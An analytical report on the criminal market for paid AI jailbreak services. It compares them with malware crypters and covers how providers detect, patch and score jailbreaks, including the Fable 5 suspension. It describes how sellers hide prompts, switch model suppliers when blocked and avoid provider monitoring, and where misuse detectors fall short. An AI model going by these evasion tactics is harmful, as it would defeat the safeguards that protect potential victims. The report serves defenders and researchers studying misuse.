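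| Automated service that ended with an arrest in June 2024 | $100 | $5,000 for one month | 14 hours |
| Private Protector | $1,000 | $2,500 for one month | 12 days |

The intervals vary too much to reliably measure how long stubs last. Private Protector's seller advertised a "very long FUD time", which fits the 12-day result, but the seller may also have priced single files high to encourage subscriptions. The $5,000 service probably appealed to criminals with many files to pack, who could use up 50 in a month without repackaging any of them often. At most, the prices suggest that sellers believed some customers expected to need new files every few days or more often.

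Koshkin's income is better evidence of what a customer would pay. SC Magazine's *Russian convicted for Kelihos botnet related charges* reports that Koshkin received nearly $3,000 a month between May 2014 and April 2017. If the service repackaged Kelihos twice a day, each copy cost about $50. At five times a day, each cost about $20, the price of a single file on HackForums several years later. So at least one botnet operator kept paying for frequent repackaging for about three years.

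### Why behaviour detection changes the cycle

A new stub does not change what the malware does when it runs, so a behaviour rule written last month can catch a file that a criminal packed this morning, even if no antivirus company has seen its stub.

Repackaging alone restores less of a crypter's value when antivirus engines detect malware by its behaviour. The seller of a crypter called Rust Crypt claimed that no engines detected its output when they only scanned the file, but admitted that four did when it ran. If those four were reacting to what the malware did, a new stub would make little difference. The malware's developer would have to change its behaviour, or the crypter would have to interfere with the antivirus product monitoring it.

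The engines may instead have detected how the stub loaded the malware into memory. A crypter developer can change the loading method, but that takes more work than changing the stub's appearance. Developers also reuse loading methods. Hammond and colleagues found code from the same public project in many of the Trickbot group's crypters, so a rule that detected that method might have caught the output of several crypters at once.

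Crypter developers adapt to products that watch programs as they run. In April 2023, the developers of Dave added code to disguise its calls to Windows functions. That same month, IBM's researchers found a version of Snow that could hide malware inside another running program, but only in a handful of samples. Major revisions to Dave were months apart, whereas some sellers promise to clean a stub within hours. It is unclear whether detection prompted these revisions, but the difference in pace is consistent with hiding behaviour being harder than hiding code.

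Behaviour detection has its own delays and gaps. The product has to let the program start, and a password stealer may finish its work before the product has recorded enough activity to block it. Strict rules can also block legitimate software, such as a backup program that encrypts many files. Malware can also behave differently from one computer to another. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* examines which behaviours stay constant across real computers and how the variation affects detection rules. It concludes that a program's behaviour depends on a mix of factors that researchers may be able to observe only by monitoring many real machines. A rule based on one sandbox run could therefore miss the same malware on a victim's computer.

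These gaps help explain why criminals still pay for crypters. A fresh stub gets the malware past the file scan, and some malware needs only a short time to run. But a seller who can replace a stub in four hours solves only part of the customer's problem if the victim's antivirus product also monitors behaviour.

Safety classifiers that check a model's answers have a similar advantage, since rewording a prompt may not help a jailbreak seller much if the classifier still recognises the answer. The comparison is imperfect because ransomware has to encrypt files, whereas a jailbreak customer can ask for a disguised answer.

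## What paid jailbreak services sell

Jailbreak sellers promise updates much as crypter sellers promise new stubs. In 2024 these services usually ran on ChatGPT. TrendAI attributed the demand for them to model updates, because companies such as OpenAI and Google were trying to block known jailbreaks with each one, and criminals could pay someone else to find new jailbreaks.

A crypter customer pays only for the disguise, whereas a jailbreak customer usually rents everything, including the model and the account. The seller is therefore a customer of the company whose safeguards the service evades. That company charges the seller for every answer and can close the account.

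Jailbreak customers also find it harder than crypter customers to check what they have bought. A crypter customer can run a packed file through a scanner before using it. A jailbreak customer can see whether the chatbot answers, but not whether the seller wrote the jailbreak, copied it from a public website or used a model that would have answered anyway. The sellers of EscapeGPT and LoopGPT openly advertised them as jailbreaks for existing models, and LoopGPT ran on FlowGPT, a public website where anyone can build a custom chatbot. BlackhatGPT was supposedly a criminal model, and its seller had made demonstration videos of it, but TrendAI traced it to OpenAI.

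### The 2023 survey

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic survey of these services. It searched 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 that advertised a total of 14 malicious AI services. It also found 198 free chatbots on FlowGPT and a similar site, Poe, that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Together, these 212 products dated from February to September 2023.

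The paid market was small and new. The first listing, for a service called CodeGPT, appeared on HackForums on 12 April 2023. The number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August. HackForums' crypter marketplace had almost 1,500 threads by that April.

Monthly subscriptions ranged from about $65 to $199, within the $25 to $210 range that HackForums sellers charged for a month of a crypter. Other services charged by the message or asked for a single payment. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, two of them as free samples, and tested what each could do.

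| Service | Price | What it ran on | Code requests that produced code that compiled | Available in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 67% | No |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Older OpenAI model | 65% | No |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Older OpenAI model | 57% | No |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Older OpenAI model | 52% | No |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak | 29% | Yes |
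| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5, no jailbreak identified | 22% | No |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored open-weight model | 21% | Yes |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | A jailbreak | 11% | Yes |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak | 5% | Yes |

Only four of the nine services relied on a jailbreak. EscapeGPT is the least certain of the four, because Lin and colleagues' summary lists it as using an uncensored model. But its network traffic referred to GPT-3.5 and to a jailbreak, and a classifier the researchers trained to recognise models by their output also identified the model as GPT-3.5.

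Three other services ran on older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. Their customers paid for answers they could have gotten directly with an OpenAI account, although the services may have given them some anonymity.

Jailbreaks were far more common among the free chatbots. The researchers recovered them from 197 of the 198, and 174 of the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5. They found 182 different jailbreaks across the free and paid products.

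### What customers received

Paid jailbreaks did not reliably produce better results than free ones. On average, code from the four paid services compiled in 28% of attempts, compared with 26% for the free chatbots on Poe and 30% for those on FlowGPT. The three services that used older OpenAI models averaged 58%. Four paid services are too few for a precise comparison, especially when one reached 67% and another 5%, but XXXGPT cost $90 a month and produced worse code than the typical free chatbot.

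Free malicious chatbots on FlowGPT had an average of 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots with other purposes. Crypter sellers face less competition from free tools, because many antivirus products would soon detect a free stub that thousands of people used. A free jailbreak can last longer if the model's provider is slow to block it.

The nine services generated 50 programs meant to exploit two known vulnerabilities in a call-centre system. Of these, 22 compiled, but none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the vulnerability. The services' phishing emails were less convincing than phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5. In a survey of 83 people, participants identified 78% of the services' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones.

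Most of the code that compiled got past VirusTotal's antivirus engines, and the engines flagged none of EscapeGPT's. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the code was new and no antivirus company could have had a signature for it.

The models have improved greatly since 2023, and the strongest ones now lose little of their ability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five of Anthropic's Claude models and gave them five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, at maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%, and the strongest jailbreak in the test reduced its score by 2%.

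A weaker model can fail to answer the question when it follows a complicated jailbreak, whereas a stronger model can follow the jailbreak and still answer. A crypter does not impair the malware in this way.

The results may not apply equally to what criminals buy. Most of the 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers, and the questions were multiple-choice. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score. In a preliminary test on a task the model had to carry out itself over a series of steps, some of the same jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by 40% on average. A jailbreak seller can therefore probably offer nearly all of the model's ability to answer questions, but perhaps not as much of its ability to run an attack.

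### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT, the best-known name in this market, went on sale in mid-2023. It originally used an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI rather than a jailbreak. TrendAI considered it the only offer from that period that looked like a real model trained on malicious data.

Lin and colleagues found two cryptocurrency addresses that received 84 payments for WormGPT, totaling $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is roughly $16,000 a month, about three times what the crypter service HeartCrypt would have earned at its advertised price. But when the researchers paid for WormGPT, they never received access, and forum users reported the same experience, so at least some of the income must have come from customers who got nothing.

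The seller closed WormGPT and blamed media pressure, but other sellers kept using the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later versions, both built on other companies' models, that the security company Cato Networks examined in 2025. One, advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other, advertised in February 2025, was a wrapper for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

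Sellers of such versions typically charged €60 to €100 a month or about €550 a year, and some offered a private installation for €5,000. The two versions looked like the same kind of product to a customer, but xAI could look for the wrapper's hidden instructions in its traffic and cancel the seller's access. Mistral had no such control over copies of Mixtral running on other people's machines.

### Xanthorox and Kriminal

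Later sellers tried harder to appear independent. Xanthorox appeared in October 2024 on a private Telegram channel, and its developer began advertising it on criminal forums in February 2025. The developer claimed to have built its models and to run them on private servers, without relying on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A subscription cost $300 a month. A $2,500 annual package included custom training, round-the-clock support and direct contact with the developer.

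Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested Xanthorox for Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. It wrote clear, working malicious code, better than most of the 2023 services had managed. But it could not search the internet, despite a menu option for it, and it had no information about fairly recent vulnerabilities.

The researchers also noticed that the developer had worked hard to remove restrictions, which makes little sense for someone who owns the model. When they asked the chatbot what it ran on, it repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro. A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but Google then confirmed that Xanthorox had been using its models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that the service relied on several commercial AI products, including Gemini.

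Dependence on Google may explain some of the service's limits. Sancho and colleagues suggest that the developer left out internet access because Google could have noticed searches of malicious websites. The developer also banned customers from making phishing sites, which the service could probably produce, and threatened to close the accounts of those who did. A jailbreak seller has good reason to restrain customers because one customer's conspicuous requests can expose the account they all use, just as one spam campaign can expose a shared stub.

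Kriminal, one of the newest services, is much cheaper and operates openly on the web. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* lists its five plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Messages included | Price per message if the customer uses them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | A limited number | Free |
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
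| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5 cents |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

Customers can also pay 10 cents for a single message, or 55 to 90 cents for a file of information about a person or company. Message limits suit a business that pays a supplier for each answer, whereas a crypter seller who has finished a stub can pack another copy at almost no cost.

Kriminal's operators advertised it as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". ThreatDown, the business security arm of the antivirus company Malwarebytes, read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser. It contained a list of suppliers, each with a link to the page where the operators top up their credit. The list describes Grok as the main engine for all chats. The chatbot also named Grok when the researchers asked what model it was.

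The code and the chatbot's answers point to the same supplier, but the code lists Grok 3 models and the answers named Grok 4. Either the operators had not updated the list or the chatbot misidentified its model. The code also mentions Anthropic's Claude, at 15 cents a message, but does not show how Kriminal got access to it. Todd points out that the chatbot's answers did not confirm the link to Claude, so the code is the only evidence for it.

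The website claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, which nobody outside the business has verified. That is only about eight messages per user. At the full price of 10 cents each, the messages would have brought in about $1,840. Income could be higher because subscribers pay whether or not they use their allowance, but these figures don't suggest a large business.

### From a free tutorial to a product

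The seller known as Trim began by giving jailbreaks away. Maor (2026) reports in *Cato CTRL Insights* that on 13 March 2026 Trim opened an account on a Russian-language crime forum and posted a detailed guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus. Trim said the post was meant to earn trust and that nothing was for sale. Sellers on HackForums also gave away copies of their crypters to earn trust.

On 21 June, 100 days later, Trim returned with a finished product called AI Pentest Checker. It scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes, using Claude Opus 4.8, a second AI model and 14 ordinary scanning tools. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners who could help make money from it. Maor does not report any sales, so it is unknown whether the product succeeded commercially.

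A customer of this service enters a web address and receives a report, without ever seeing a jailbreak. The jailbroken model does only part of the work. If it began refusing, the other tools would still find some weaknesses, and Trim could look for another model to replace it. This makes the product less vulnerable to a patch than a chatbot whose only attraction is answering forbidden questions.

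It also fits the way criminals seem to use AI. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) says the market has moved past the early excitement about malicious chatbots and criminals now mostly use AI to speed up routine work.

### Whether the suppliers acted

Google is the only supplier in these cases known to have shut down a seller's accounts. By 12 February 2026, it had disabled every account and project it had linked to Xanthorox. Google did not report how long this took or whether Xanthorox stopped working. The service used several companies' products, so it could have continued without Gemini.

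Much less is publicly known about the other services. xAI and Mistral did not respond when The Record asked about the two WormGPT versions. Maor does not mention any action by Anthropic against Trim. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) reported on 19 August that Kriminal was violating Grok's terms, which ban jailbreaking and reselling answers. Neither AI company involved had said by then whether it had acted against the accounts, and neither appears to have announced anything by early December. They may have closed accounts without saying so.

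ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only part of the business. The payment company, for example, sees a cryptocurrency transfer but not what the customer bought. This argument is less convincing for xAI, because ThreatDown found that Kriminal adds the same hidden instructions to every request, and xAI receives them. A Cato researcher told The Record that xAI could in theory use such instructions to identify a wrapper and cancel its access, but warned that this could become a cat-and-mouse game.

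The companies that hosted the 2023 chatbots did little to remove them, which gave sellers little reason to replace their jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues reported the free chatbots to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. By March 2024, 86% of those on FlowGPT and 70% of those on Poe were still available, and they could not tell whether their reports had led to any of the removals. The seller of XXXGPT kept a free demonstration on Poe throughout the study, from July 2023 to March 2024.

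### Resold prompts and scams

A service can work well even if its seller has contributed very little. Part of EscapeGPT's jailbreak, which Lin and colleagues recovered, closely resembled one already available on a public website. EscapeGPT was the best service in the test at writing code, but its customers were paying $64.98 a month for something they could probably have found for free. The researchers also found that public jailbreaks could produce malicious content very similar to that of the paid services.

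A crypter stub loses value as more people use it. Publishing a jailbreak also exposes it to the model's provider, but the EscapeGPT case suggests that in 2023 a seller could still charge for one that was already public, which is a major difference from crypters. Providers have since added stronger safeguards, so sellers who rely on public jailbreaks may have a harder time now.

Some sellers delivered nothing. Besides WormGPT, Lin and colleagues paid for FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but received neither, although both websites promised to email access as soon as the payment cleared. DarkBERT's seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them. TrendAI thought FraudGPT might be a scam because its seller described it in detail but offered no demonstration.

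BlackhatGPT is a more complicated case because TrendAI had found a working interface behind its demonstration video. The seller may have had a real product but kept customers' money without delivering it. Customers could not learn this from the adverts. The listing pages Lin and colleagues examined contained no reports of scams, although users complained about four of the services elsewhere.

Other sellers deliver a chatbot but lie about what it does. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes how the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked code of one "hacker AI". The service ran on an open-weight Mistral model with instructions to act as if it had no restrictions. Its answers mostly summarised public articles about cybersecurity. The seller advertised automatic scanning and the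 creation of viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed.

The leak also includes a rare count of paying customers. Of the more than 4,000 people who had registered, only about 200 had paid. Registration figures can therefore greatly exaggerate demand, which is another reason to be cautious about Kriminal's figure of 2,300 active users.

The same research found such access on sale for $60 to $700, while CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) puts ordinary subscriptions at $20 to $50. Even $700 is far below the price of the top package in the crypter market, which is $20,000. Sellers of jailbreaks and supposed criminal models seem to target mostly individuals and beginners. Ransomware groups might pay much more for a reliable service, but could arrange it privately, where researchers would not see the price.

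The market may be becoming more reliable. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* reports that by the end of 2025 the market had consolidated around durable jailbreak services, while independent criminal models still mostly did not exist. SecurityBrief Asia, reporting Trend Micro's findings, says that many tools advertised as "uncensored" still disappear quickly and that the sellers who last tend to focus on bypassing mainstream models' restrictions.

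Sancho and colleagues attribute this preference to the quality and low cost of commercial models, which criminals could not match by running their own. That advantage may be shrinking. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models now match the results of closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after five to 13 months. Check Point Research found forum users exploring such models to avoid moderation and account bans (*AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026*, 2026). Markovic reports on a seller who offers an uncensored service in place of jailbreaks (*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, 2026).

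### Whether sellers replace blocked jailbreaks

There is little evidence that sellers keep their promise of updates. None of these investigations documents a seller replacing a jailbreak product with a working one after a provider's patch broke it. No jailbreak service has left a public record comparable to Trickbot's leaked messages.

The available evidence suggests that the 2023 services seldom needed to replace a jailbreak. Five of the nine that Lin and colleagues tested were unavailable by March 2024. Three stopped working because OpenAI retired the older models they used on 4 January 2024, and the other two because their websites closed. Lin and colleagues do not attribute any of the five failures to a blocked jailbreak, though one could have contributed to the closure of EscapeGPT, whose seller gave no reason.

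The other three services that relied on jailbreaks were still available. Their sellers might have updated them, or the original jailbreaks might have kept working for months. The researchers did not repeat their quality tests, so the services may no longer have worked well. Adverts are even less informative, since 24 of the 25 original listings were still up in March 2024, including those for services that no longer existed.

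A few signs suggest more active maintenance in 2026. Trim said that AI Pentest Checker used material from a leaked configuration of Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 12 days earlier. If this is true, Trim was adding new material quickly, but not in response to a patch. Kriminal's website has a public changelog, which could show when its operators repaired a jailbreak, but ThreatDown does not report what it contains. The durability that Trend Micro describes is also indirect evidence, because a service that lasts through several model updates has probably had to change something.

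Kriminal may not have had to change its jailbreak. Its code lists models from several companies, and its customers see invented names such as "Nexus" in place of Grok, so the operators could move Nexus to another company's model without telling anyone. Xanthorox also drew on several suppliers, and Trim's original tutorial recommended using other models when Claude refused. A seller whose jailbreak stops working on one model can therefore try a less protected one. Customers might get worse answers, but the service would stay open. A crypter seller can't switch targets this way, because the customer's file has to get past whichever antivirus product the victim has installed.

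## How AI providers find and block a known jailbreak

The sellers of Kriminal and Xanthorox can switch to another company's model when a jailbreak stops working. How often they must switch depends on how well each provider finds jailbreaks and how quickly it blocks them. Providers publish little about either. The best-documented patch is the one Anthropic made to Fable 5 in June 2026, under unusual pressure from the US government.

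### The steps of a patch

A patch starts with an example of the jailbreak, which may come from an outside researcher or from the provider's own logs. Staff try to reproduce it and decide how serious it is. If they decide to fix it, they gather more examples, including variations on the original, and retrain a safety classifier to recognise them. They then run the new classifier on harmless requests to see how many it blocks by mistake. Once that number is low enough, they install the classifier on the provider's servers.

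Changing a classifier is much quicker than changing the main model. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) explains that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its built-in refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

By 2024, researchers were trying to reduce the number of examples a defender needs to block a jailbreak. In an approach called rapid response, the defender takes a handful of examples, has an AI model write many similar ones, and trains the classifier on them to block a whole class of jailbreaks instead of one wording. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, arguing that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class.

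AI providers have an advantage over antivirus companies when they release a fix. A new antivirus signature protects a machine only after the machine downloads it. An AI provider updates the classifier on its own servers, so the new version checks every request, including those from a jailbreak wrapper.

The change may still take time to reach everyone, because other companies also host some providers' models. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic restored it on its own products first and said Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services would follow as quickly as possible.

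### How providers learn of jailbreaks

Providers find some jailbreaks in their own records. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, Claude receives an added instruction to assess whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it could cause, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

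These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any misuse that both missed. A jailbreak that works on Claude while it answers might also distort Claude's assessment afterwards. But Anthropic has used the method to find large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed, and has used the results to improve its other classifiers.

A provider can search only the conversations it keeps. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that its staff can study jailbreaks, and admits that this has reduced its goodwill with customers. Misuse is harder to detect when Anthropic does not retain a customer's data, especially if someone spreads a harmful task over many requests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that in November the company began a public test of a system that looks for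 such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

Outside researchers find other jailbreaks, but often have no good way to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for jailbreaks that produce answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the companies then grade their reports by unpublished criteria. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, says that despite those contacts, companies dispute the severity of its findings and decide for themselves when to act.

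Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks. After the government intervened over Fable 5, it started a program on HackerOne, a website where companies collect reports of security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports submitted to the program. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the two programs better than the severity of the risks does.

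Public competitions are another source of examples. The security company Gray Swan includes 19 competitions in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and tests new models with the attacks that participants find.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the company formerly called xAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI tells researchers to email its safety team instead. Barton-Cooper emailed the team in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon.

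Kriminal uses xAI's Grok to answer its customers, as did one later version of WormGPT, and Xanthorox relied partly on Google's Gemini. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. Passing one test doesn't guarantee that a model is secure, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three services are too few to show that sellers choose models for their weak safeguards, and price may matter more. But a seller would have good reason to choose a provider whose models are easy to jailbreak and that is slow to answer reports.

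Poor reporting channels may also increase the supply of jailbreaks to sellers. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid ways to report it. Its own program for cyber jailbreaks is unpaid, so it does little to remove that incentive.

Antivirus companies also learn from one another, because a single upload to VirusTotal can expose a stub to many of them. AI companies have only begun to build such a system. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information. But the bounty programs' non-disclosure agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company that a jailbreak also works on its model.

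Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected company and publish how long each took to fix the problem. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wants the government to collect reports centrally and assess their severity. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated fixes for ordinary software since 1988. The tool depends on AI companies choosing to take part. Nobody currently publishes the typical time between a jailbreak report and a fix.

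### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number working on safeguards.

Amazon researchers found a way past those safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on 12 June, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models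 for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says the order gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to infer which jailbreak had caused it. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the behaviour in the report. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Anthropic announced the new classifier. Fable 5 returned the next day.

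Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, says that US government testers verified this figure. Anthropic's announcement mentions only the testers' general praise for the old and new safeguards, and does not say that they reproduced the result.

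Anthropic has not said when it began or finished training the classifier, so the 18 days between the order and the announcement do not show how long the engineering took. The classifier may have been ready well before the government lifted the controls. The company also had an exceptional reason to hurry, since it could not sell its newest model in the meantime. A report of an ordinary jailbreak might wait much longer for a fix.

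Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also produce the exploit demonstration. The company said the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work that the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

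Some security researchers also objected that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. Defenders have to find software vulnerabilities before they can fix them. According to Resilient Cyber, Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty program and had reviewed parts of the Amazon report, made a similar point.

The exploit demonstration is harder to dismiss because the safeguards failed to block something they were meant to block. In a list published after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic includes exploit development among the high-risk activities that the model's classifiers should block, even though security professionals do it legitimately. Anthropic's comparison with other models shows that this failure gave attackers little they could not already get, but it does not show that the same technique would have been harmless against a more difficult target. Anthropic does say it saw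 no sign of the advanced abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about jailbreak severity, which AI companies and governments had no common way to measure. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

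| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that other tools already provide | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models an attack requires | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
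| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted researcher | A technique that is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines the level, which is CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the provider had no quick way to block it.

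A jailbreak sold as a service would probably score high on ease of weaponisation, because the customer only has to type a question. Its discoverability score is less clear, because anyone can buy answers through a wrapper, but the seller keeps the prompt hidden.

Severity is supposed to determine how quickly the provider responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It was also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its June announcement gives no deadlines for less serious jailbreaks, so those could be fixed quickly or not at all. Some crypter sellers, by contrast, promise a replacement stub within a stated number of hours.

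A jailbreak's score can fall even if nobody patches it, because capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw would have been extremely valuable to an attacker. The same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell. Any jailbreak with a zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 overall, however easy it is to use.

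By the same rule, the Amazon technique would presumably be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything in the report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier for it and accepted more false positives. The government's order evidently influenced that decision more than the jailbreak's severity did.

Old malware, such as a password stealer, does just as much harm after a rival product appears, so antivirus companies have to keep detecting it. An AI provider, by contrast, can reasonably stop worrying about a jailbreak once free models give the same answers, which might be one reason some old jailbreaks still work. This reasoning could also make providers complacent if each excused its own weak safeguards by pointing to those of its competitors. Anthropic avoided that problem in the Fable 5 case, at least for the vulnerabilities, by saying that the other models had found them without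 a jailbreak.

The scale has an older model, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, whose author helped found a competing project, calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but warns against repeating the mistakes organisations made with CVSS. For years, US government agencies set deadlines for fixing software mainly by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced that policy with one that takes into account exploitation and other circumstances.

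Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness because it has no separate axis for how many people are using a jailbreak, although heavy use could justify raising the level. Resilient Cyber adds that the danger depends on what the model can do, since a jailbroken customer-service chatbot poses much less risk than an AI agent with access to a company's main systems. Resilient Cyber also questions whether AI companies should control a scale that rates failures in their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want companies to extend it beyond cyberattacks.

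Companies had not agreed on a final standard by November. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system that month for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of the four axes in Anthropic's draft, so the Forum may have based its proposal on that draft. If the Forum's members adopt the system, two companies that receive the same jailbreak should at least be able to agree on how urgent it is.

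### What retraining achieves

Piet and colleagues measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes when it is no longer updated. They assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, then trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week. People labelled only the first month of data. After that, the detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the detector that stayed fixed. Using human labels instead did not improve the results.

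Training a detector on its own labels could easily reinforce its mistakes. It worked here because the jailbreaks changed slowly and the detector was already accurate after the first month. With only one week of labelled data to start from, the self-trained detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks even at a higher false-positive rate of 0.3%, while one retrained with human labels missed 0.2%.

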